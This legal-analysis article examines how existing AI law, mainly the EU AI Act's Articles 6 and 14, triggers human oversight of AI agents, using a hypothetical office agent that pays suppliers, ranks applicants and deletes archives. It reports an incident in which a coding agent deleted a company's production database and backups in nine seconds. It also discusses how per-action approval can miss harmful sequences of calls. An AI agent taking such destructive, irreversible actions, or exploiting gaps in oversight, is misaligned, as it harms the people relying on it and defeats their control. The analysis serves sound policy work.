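# Action-based and system-based triggers for human oversight in existing AI law

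## AI agents, human oversight and legal triggers

In AI law, human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person watch, correct, stop or approve what an AI system does. A law that requires oversight has to specify when the duty applies, and that condition is called the trigger. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the trigger is mostly the legal class of the system. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, it is a serious decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. In a few other laws, the trigger is a particular act.

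The first two approaches work most easily with software that does one job, such as scoring loan applications. AI agents do many jobs. One agent may take thousands of actions in a week, most of them trivial and a few that could seriously harm someone. Neither the product's name nor its legal class is enough to identify the harmful ones.

### How an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions through software tools, with little human involvement along the way. EU law does not define the term. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, places agents under the Act's general definition of an AI system and describes the Commission's thinking about them as preliminary. Researchers who need to count agents have had to set their own criteria. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer,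 Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, included a product only if it could write to a computer as well as read from it, and could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction.

An AI agent generally starts with a goal from the user, such as "clear this month's invoices", which a language model breaks into steps. For the first step, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, to software that can search a database, send an email or instruct a bank. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads it, revises the plan if something went wrong, and requests the next tool, until the work is finished or it gets stuck. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. A chatbot can also do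 harm, but usually only when somebody acts on what it wrote.

An action here is a single step by which an agent changes something outside itself. Overwriting a customer's record is an action in this sense, but looking it up is not. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its "autonomy". Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and autonomy is how far it decides its own steps. An agent that has access to every system but must ask before each step has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that make a mistake more likely, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions among those that affect how severe it is.

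Irreversible actions by AI agents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figures are rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged each call separately and out of context, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The sample also includes calls that only read information, so the irreversible share of the remaining calls must be higher. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes a thousand calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily.

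A small example will serve to compare the laws. A firm of 80 people uses one general office agent, which it licenses from a vendor that sells it for office work of every kind. In a single morning the agent:

- (a) summarises a report;
- (b) pays a supplier €40,000;
- (c) ranks the applicants for a job and emails a rejection to the last;
- (d) deletes the only copy of a customer archive;
- (e) closes a customer's account on suspicion of fraud.

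Nobody at the firm sees any of this before it takes effect. Most of it is ordinary work for such products. Nannini and colleagues report that agents in use already trigger payments, rank candidates and draft rejection emails. The summary barely counts as an action, since at most it adds a file to a folder. In (c) the ranking changes nothing outside the agent until the email is sent. The firm cannot recover the archive, but it may get the €40,000 back if the supplier cooperates. It can also reopen the account, though the customer may have gone some weeks without it.

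### What each form of oversight can prevent

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission distinguished a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, a human "on the loop", who monitors the system, and a human "in command", who controls whether and how it runs. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at a Polish firm, adds in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that the person may learn what the system is doing before, during or after the effect. Together, these distinctions give four practical forms of oversight: prior approval, monitoring with a power to interrupt, control over use, and review afterwards.

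Prior approval means that an action cannot take effect until a person has agreed to it. This form of oversight is best suited to actions whose results nobody can reverse. Wojdyło imagines an AI system that watches several thousand students sit an exam and ejects those it suspects of cheating. A wrongly ejected student has lost the exam, so the overseer must see each case, with enough time to think, before the student has to leave. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

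Prior approval depends on the approver's attention, which is limited. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who click through repeated prompts stop noticing what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before each action by default. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned these prompts off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This increase is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also reflect growing and justified trust.

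Even an attentive approver may defer to the machine. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection rules in the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The paper also warns of overseers who lack the authority or courage to refuse.

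A subtler gap is that agents take many small actions, each with low stakes, whose combined consequences can be severe. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) starts from this problem. Someone who approves actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. For example, each of forty €1,000 payments would look more harmless than item (b). Approving every action is also a burden, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for having an agent, which is that it works by itself.

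Monitoring with a power to interrupt suits harm that builds up gradually. If an agent starts sending the wrong letter to 500 customers, a person watching can halt it after the tenth. Such monitoring is nearly useless against an action that finishes before anyone can react. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, an American software company, in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in the Australian Computer Society's report *Gone in 9 seconds*. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

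Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they reviewed. Four others ran autonomously and documented no way to do this, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which the company interprets as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Relying on monitoring is sensible with code, where a programmer can usually restore the earlier version, but less so with bank transfers, which are often harder to reverse.

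The phrase "real-time oversight" is ambiguous on this point. The European Data Protection Supervisor uses it for the period in which a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, while Wojdyło uses it for watching the effect as it happens, with no chance to prevent it. A statute or contract that provides only for "real-time oversight" therefore leaves open whether anyone could have intervened in time to save the archive.

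Control over use works earlier and more bluntly. The firm can decline to use the agent, or use it without access to the bank so that it cannot pay anyone. The great advantage of this control is that it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but it blocks good payments along with bad ones and guards only against dangers that somebody foresaw. A person in command may also check results in bulk. In Wojdyło's example, an overseer ensures that an AI system for awarding pay rises meets some standard of parity but doesn't review individual cases, so the check doesn't help an employee who was wrongly refused a rise.

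In a review afterwards, a person examines what the agent did and corrects what can still be corrected. This may be enough for item (e) if it happens quickly, and for item (c) if the post is still open. It can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single case, such as a ranking that keeps putting older applicants at the bottom. For item (d), it provides an explanation and perhaps a better rule for next time. The reviewer needs a record, and only 10 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined provide detailed traces of the agent's actions together with its visible reasoning.

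Every form fails somewhere, so the usual advice is to mix them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer chains of work, and recommends human decisions at set points that depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In one arrangement IMDA describes, the agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as wiping a database or paying out more than a set sum, and then needs a person's consent. The same framework describes the practice of Dayos, a company that lets its IT agent reset passwords without an engineer, requires an engineer's approval before the agent corrects a faulty connection between systems, and bars it from live software releases.

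Action-tiered approval here means any scheme in which minor actions run freely, more serious ones are logged or trigger a notice, and the most serious need prior approval. Grading the actions is a hard problem. These schemes are voluntary guidance and company practice, so a firm that ignores them breaks no law unless an existing provision requires the same thing.

### Four questions that an oversight duty answers

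Such a provision is easier to find if we break each oversight duty into four parts: what triggers it, what it requires, who owes it, and whether it applies before or after the act. People who say that a law "requires human oversight" usually specify only the second part, and do so loosely.

The trigger for an oversight rule does not determine what the rule requires, including whether a person must approve individual actions. A legislature could write an action-based rule that covers every payment above €10,000 but requires only a log entry. It could also write a system-based rule that covers only recruitment software but requires a person to approve every rejection before it goes out.

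Who owes the duty matters because one party alone may lack the knowledge or control needed to address the problem. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its authority. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. The vendor can build a pause into every payment but does not know whether €40,000 is a normal bill for this customer. The firm does know, but may be unable to add a pause that the software lacks.

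A right to have a person review a decision is a form of oversight, and sometimes a valuable one, but it takes effect after the act. For an irreversible action, only a duty that applies beforehand is of much use.

### The three triggers

A system-based trigger depends on the legal class of the AI system, which applies to everything the system does. In the AI Act, the most important class is "high-risk", and whether a system belongs to it depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states for it. A lawyer can normally determine the class from the product's documents before anyone switches the product on.

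A decision-based trigger applies when a certain kind of decision is made about a person. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known example. The documents alone cannot establish that such a trigger applies, because a lawyer also has to know whether a decision was made, whom it concerned, how seriously it affected them, and what part, if any, a human played in it.

An action-based trigger depends on the particular act about to be carried out, such as a transfer of money above a set sum or the destruction of a record. The class of software is irrelevant, and the act need not concern any individual. This suits agents well, but someone, or more likely some software, has to determine correctly whether the trigger applies before every action, perhaps thousands of times a week, while the action waits.

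Applied to the five things that the office agent did that morning, the three triggers pick out different ones.

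## Oversight duties that depend on how a system is classified

Under the AI Act, all five actions share one answer, which depends on whether the office agent is a high-risk AI system.

Article 6 contains the test. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the text as amended in July 2026, sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk, one for AI in regulated products and one for AI meant for certain listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the fullest guide to how regulators will read the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the consultation stayed open until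 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so details may still change.

### AI in regulated products

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if two conditions hold. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. Software that looks for tumours in scans would typically be classified as high-risk this way.

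The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified and partly narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that controls a lift's brakes is a safety component, but software that only decides where the empty lift should wait is not.

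The Omnibus also moved the machinery law to Section B of Annex I. Most of the Act, including its oversight requirement, does not apply directly to products in that section, so any oversight duty has to come from the product's own legislation. For products in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent product rules can limit the Act's requirements, including the one for human oversight.

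The office agent is not part of any regulated product, so only the other route can catch it.

### The listed uses

Annex III lists particular uses in each of eight areas, such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive, so a system that works in one of these areas but has no listed use is not high-risk under this route. In employment, the listed uses include recruitment and selection, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring staff performance. In essential services, they include scoring people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance.

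Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess the system against the list before putting it on the market.

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission writes that human involvement has "no effect" on classification under Annex III, because it cannot change what a system is for. One of its examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by requiring a person to approve each rejection email before it is sent. The Commission's position seems right, given how readily reviewers defer to a machine, but it also means that classification gives vendors no reason to adopt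 action-tiered approval.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the European Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, especially where these are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. For example, terms of service that forbid use in recruitment are not enough if the sales materials show the system screening CVs.

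This is probably the most important paragraph in the draft for sellers of general agents, and it is open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, so a provider that never mentions recruitment could argue that it did not specify that use. The Commission's reading is easier to defend when the provider makes a sweeping claim, such as "office work of every kind", because hiring is plainly office work. A court might be less willing to conclude that a merely vague brochure specifies high-risk uses.

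### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed use but does not pose a significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
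- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, but it does not require a separate assessment of the remaining risk once a system meets one of them. The provider itself decides whether its system meets a condition, documents that decision and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

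In the draft's recruitment examples, software can be exempt if it schedules interviews, acknowledges applications or checks a lawyer's membership number against the bar's register, but not if it scores or ranks applicants, because a ranking is a value judgement. Similarly, a tool that gives an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim does only preparatory work, while one that recommends how to decide the claim plays a decisive role.

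Paragraph 71 allows a provider to cite human involvement as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only refines work a person has finished. The provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring that somebody be involved.

Despite this exemption, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a company's hiring decisions for departures from past patterns. The tool might have qualified for the exemption under the third condition, but it does not because it also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

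### When several agents count as one system

Vendors often build a product from several smaller agents. One might extract data from CVs, another score the applicants and a third write the emails. On its own, the agent that extracts data could be exempt.

In paragraph 75, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence an individual decision. An exemption for one module then no longer applies. The Commission expressly extends this principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, provided that those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk classification by dividing up their software.

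Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can remain exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A separable function falls outside the high-risk class altogether if the provider puts it into service independently and it contributes to no high-risk purpose.

Read literally, paragraph 90 denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring a high-risk purpose. It refers back to paragraph 72, which deals with the evaluation of natural persons, so the drafters presumably meant paragraph 75, which has a narrower condition. The difference matters to a vendor whose interview scheduler runs inside a larger agent, and the final version should clarify which condition applies.

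### Classifying the office agent

The vendor in the example sells its agent for all kinds of office work. Unless the vendor's materials consistently exclude recruitment, paragraph 12 brings recruitment within the intended purpose, and the agent falls under point 4(a) of Annex III. The exemption does not help, because the agent has to evaluate applicants' suitability from their personal data to rank them, and this is almost certainly profiling.

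The whole agent is then high-risk, even when it writes a trivial summary, because Article 6 classifies systems rather than individual tasks. The vendor could argue under paragraph 76 that the summarising function is separable. That would be a good argument if the vendor sold the summariser as a separate product, but it is weak for an agent in which a single model plans every task and uses the same tools. A vendor that wants to keep most of its product out of the high-risk class would do better to remove the recruitment function and sell it separately.

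High-risk status does not require anyone to read every summary. Authorities also consider the system's intended purpose when they assess compliance with the Act's requirements, so the vendor has some room to provide lighter oversight for lighter work. Article 14 determines whether the Act ever requires approval of a single action.

If the vendor has excluded recruitment in all its materials, it would still have to exclude the other listed uses to keep the agent from being classified as high-risk. A general office agent can end up doing several of these, such as assigning tasks to employees based on their past behaviour or examining a sole trader's personal finances before offering credit. If the vendor excludes them all, the agent is not high-risk, and the Act's high-risk rules require no human oversight of anything it does.

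The €40,000 payment and the deletion both fall outside the oversight duty because Annex III has no entry for payments of any size or for destroying records. Article 6 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its test does not include how much money an action moves or whether anyone can undo it. A company that pays the wrong supplier has normally suffered only a financial loss. Deleting the archive is a harder case because customers may depend on its contents, but no listed use covers it. A coding agent sold only for writing software would also fall outside the duty, even if it wiped a production database as the one at PocketOS did.

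Closing the customer's account is not a listed use either, although it may hurt a person more than the other actions do. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The entries on law enforcement cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf. According to the European Commission, an accounting firm acts on its own behalf when it looks for money laundering to meet its own legal obligations. The same reasoning would apply to a firm that investigates its own customers.

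Oddly, the same payment by the same software falls under the high-risk rules if the vendor's brochure covers hiring, but can fall outside them if the brochure rules hiring out.

### When the customer changes the purpose

The firm in the example used its agent to rank applicants. If the vendor had excluded recruitment, the firm might become the provider under Article 25. A company becomes the provider when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or modifies another system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

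It is unclear whether a firm that asks an agent to rank some applicants has modified the agent's intended purpose or merely misused it. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specified, and it has a separate concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside that purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve this. The question matters more for agents than for older software because a user can put an agent to a new use by typing one sentence.

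If the firm becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that system. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the firm access for testing. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. The duty does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

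A well-drafted exclusion therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk class and relieves the vendor of any duty to help a customer who brings the agent into that class. The 80-person firm would have to ensure adequate human oversight of software it did not write, possibly without the documentation needed to do so. Many firms in that position would probably not realise that they had become providers.

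### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 6(5) also required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until more than three months later.

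The rules will also exempt any system sold before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption may not cover many agents for long, because vendors update them frequently and a new underlying model might well count as a significant change.

### Whether the Commission could list a kind of action

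Article 7 allows the Commission to add or modify uses in Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can do this only if the systems are intended for use in one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed.

When the Commission compares risks, it must consider several factors that would also matter in grading actions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 7*, these include how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and whether its outcome is easily reversible. Under the article, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Irreversibility is thus already a criterion in the AI Act, but the Commission applies it when deciding what to put on the list,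 and nobody has to apply it again when an agent is about to act.

The Commission almost certainly could not add "paying more than €10,000" or "deleting the only copy of a record" in such general terms. Commercial payments and record-keeping belong to none of the eight areas, and a payment to a supplier rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights.

Some existing entries already describe acts. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and point 5(d) covers systems that dispatch emergency services. The Commission could perhaps add a similarly narrow entry for systems intended to cut off a person's access to an essential private service, such as a bank account. That might cover some account closures like item (e), if the service were essential and the risk comparable. The trigger would still be the system's intended purpose.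 A bank's agent with this purpose would be high-risk in everything it did, but closing an account would not make an agent high-risk if it was intended for something else.

Covering payments and deletions in general would require a new area, which only the legislature can create. The review clause, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to first evaluate whether to extend the areas or add new ones by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also review the uses within the existing areas every year.

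The European Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), records that many member states saw no need to amend Annex III, and that seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it premature to revise a list that nobody had yet applied. Under the report's reasoning, an addition requires a demonstrable and comparable risk, so "technological novelty or public concern" is not enough. The arrival of agents therefore does not justify an amendment by itself.

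The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that define which kinds of AI system a conformity assessment body may examine. The list does not affect which agents are high-risk.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a second system-based law. It regulates "high-impact AI", meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Under Article 34, businesses that offer high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The duty is in force, but the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, which means none before late January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Much as in Europe, ranking job applicants could make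 the office agent high-impact, but paying a supplier or deleting an archive would not.

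## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and approval of single actions

If the vendor never excluded recruitment, the office agent is a high-risk AI system, and Article 14 will apply to the whole agent from December 2027. Commentators already disagree about whether the article requires a person to approve an individual email, payment or deletion before the agent carries it out.

### The five paragraphs

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty falls on the provider, so a vendor that sells a high-risk agent with no way to see or halt what it does breaches the article even if its customers make no mistakes.

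Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards are applied. This includes risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Financial loss is not listed, so the vendor need not provide oversight for the €40,000 payment, even though the agent as a whole is high-risk.

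However, paragraph 2 also covers uses other than the one that made the system high-risk. The office agent is high-risk because it is used for recruitment, but its intended purpose also includes closing customers' accounts. The vendor therefore has to consider whether the agent might close accounts in a discriminatory way, even though account closure is not a listed use.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

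Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
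- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Every item is something a person must be able to do, and none requires the system to wait for a person to act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the limits of penalties for poor oversight, summarises Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. This is a fair reading of Article 14, although Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign somebody to oversee the system.

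Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, and it forbids the deployer from acting on a match until two people have confirmed it.

### Whether oversight must reach every action

*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that Article 14 already requires oversight action by action. Oversight must be effective while the system is in use, but an agent makes one tool call after another, and no test before launch can cover all the combinations it will try. The post concludes that, for agents, the obligation "only bites at the granularity of the action". For every consequential action, the software around the agent would have to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason.

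The post's description of agents is accurate. In its example, a hypothetical agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless by itself, but together they are a standard pattern of data theft. This example weakens the conclusion a little, because someone who approves the three calls one at a time could miss the theft. It supports monitoring sequences of actions at least as much as approving single ones.

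Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system so that effective oversight is possible, while Article 26 governs what the deployer then has to do. The post is less accurate about the law because it treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers to oversee agents while they run.

The larger problem is the inference from "effective" oversight to approval of "every action". Paragraph 4 qualifies the whole list of abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate", and it is hard to see how checking every trivial step could always be proportionate. The listed ability most relevant to single actions is the power to override the output "in any particular situation". This requires fairly fine control, since a recruiter who could only stop the entire deployment could not block one rejection. But it does not require the recruiter to approve every rejection.

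In a forum reply, Remy Wehrung objected that constant escalation would amount to a "computational pre-clearance architecture", and that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every keystroke. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that retail banks do score every transaction in real time and pass a small fraction to human reviewers. This design is sensible but more modest than the original claim, since software checks every transaction and people see very few of them. Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system, so automatic scoring helps only insofar as it brings the right cases to a person's attention.

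*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "policy engine" that examines an agent's path so far before each step. The paper calls a pause for human approval a direct implementation of Article 14, but warns that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". Requiring approval for every action would probably fail the letter as well, because an overseer who has to approve a thousand actions a day is likely to approve them by habit, and a provider could hardly call that effective oversight under paragraph 1.

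*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) goes further in separating oversight from approval. It classifies people by their causal role in a system's decisions and concludes that an overseer is not a necessary link in the default causal chain. An overseer can intervene but need not take part in each decision, whereas nothing happens until an approver takes part. This fits paragraph 4 well, but it cannot be true of Article 14 as a whole, because paragraph 5 makes two people necessary links under the same heading, "Human oversight".

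The narrower claim that some irreversible actions need a control that works in advance does seem right. Wojdyło's exam software, which ejects suspected cheats, is high-risk because Annex III lists monitoring students for cheating. A power to "reverse" an ejection is useless once the exam is over, so a vendor whose software ejects students instantly would struggle to show that anyone can oversee it effectively.

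Even here, the vendor could either hold each ejection for approval or remove the software's power to eject and have it alert an invigilator instead. Article 14 appears to require some control that works in advance when an action could irreversibly harm health, safety or fundamental rights and later intervention would be useless, but it does not require that control to be prior approval.

### Different levels of oversight within one system

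Paragraph 3 is the best legal basis for action-tiered approval. It rules out a single fixed level of oversight for all high-risk systems, and it lets the provider choose the means.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the risks, autonomy and context of use "of the high-risk AI system", not of each action. A strict reader could therefore conclude that each system gets one level of oversight. That would be an odd result for a general agent, whose context of use changes when it moves from summarising a report to rejecting an applicant. The article also refers to "measures" in the plural and does not require all of them to apply to everything the system does.

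Paragraph 5 requires "the measures referred to in paragraph 3" to ensure that two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. The legislature therefore considered that a paragraph 3 measure can require confirmation before an act. A provider that holds certain actions for approval is using a kind of oversight that Article 14 already provides for.

Paragraph 3 requires commensurate oversight, but it does not require tiers. If the vendor gives a rejection email the same light supervision as a summary, the supervision may be too weak for the email. The vendor can correct this by adding a tier, supervising everything more closely, or stopping the agent from sending rejections. Adding a tier will often be the cheapest way to comply.

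A reasonable scheme might let the office agent produce the summary without approval. The rejection email would wait until a recruiter has looked at the ranking, because a biased ranking threatens the applicant's right not to suffer discrimination. The account closure would take effect at once but alert a member of staff who can reopen the account the same day. If the customer would lose something important in the meantime, approval beforehand would be safer.

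The vendor may add approval for the payment, and many customers would want it, but Article 14 gives them no right to it. It is less clear whether Article 14 requires approval for the deletion, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and destroying the only copy of a customer archive could deprive people of records about themselves. If the archive contains only old price lists, no protected interest is at stake and Article 14 does not require approval.

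The vendor makes most of these judgements alone. As *Regulating AI Agents* points out, the Act does not require regulators to approve systems before they go on the market, and it requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. An authority may later disagree with the vendor's tiers, perhaps after a complaint.

### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 applies to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people remotely by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Face unlock on a phone is not covered, because it only confirms that the user is who they claim to be.

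The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a system at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the guards cannot turn the visitor away until two people have separately checked the match, assuming the law allows that use at all. According to Recital 73, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries could be enough to record the checks.

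Under a broad exception, the requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force is therefore exempt only if such a law exists. Still, legislatures can set the rule aside only in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26* contains a partly overlapping approval rule. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation, either beforehand or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The request must go to a court or to an administrative authority whose binding decisions are open to judicial review. Police need no authorisation when they use the system to identify a possible suspect for the first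 time, provided they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that relate directly to the crime. If the authority refuses, the police must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it. They may never take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

Under Article 26, the authority approves a use of the system, possibly after the search has begun, whereas under Article 14(5) the two people approve a particular match before anyone acts on it. Article 14(5) combines two triggers. The legal class of the system determines whether the rule applies, and an intended act determines when the two people have to check the match.

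Paragraph 5 is also good evidence that the rest of Article 14 does not require prior approval. When the legislature wanted prior approval, it said what had to wait, how many people had to agree and what qualifications they needed. Paragraph 4 contains nothing similar. Paragraph 5 introduces the check with the words "in addition", which suggests that the ordinary measures do not already include it. It would be difficult to persuade a court that every other high-risk system is subject to an unwritten approval rule.

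The contrast shows that prior approval is not a general requirement, but approval may still be necessary to make oversight effective in a particular case. The legislature itself decided that approval is necessary for biometric identification, and left providers of exam software or recruitment agents to work out what oversight is needed given the risks.

### How a provider's tier can bind a deployer

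If the vendor decides that a recruiter should approve rejection emails before the agent sends them, four articles connect that decision to the firm that uses the agent.

The decision begins with Article 9, which requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, describes oversight as one of the risk controls the provider must implement and verify as part of this process. The technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on risk management also requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify the characteristics that affect its risks.

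Article 14(3) lets the vendor choose where to put the control. The vendor can build a pause into the software so that the email cannot go out until someone approves it. If it instead chooses a measure for the deployer under point (b), the software may be able to send the email immediately, and the protection depends on the firm carrying out that measure. The measure must be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which should prevent a vendor from asking an 80-person firm to review a thousand actions a day.

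Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the vendor must then include the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14 in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system in accordance with its instructions. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, the firm must arrange for that approval.

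Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt reject this last step in *Regulating AI Agents*, writing that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They accept that deployers must follow the instructions, but argue that this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, with suspension when a risk arises. On their reading, the only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent staff.

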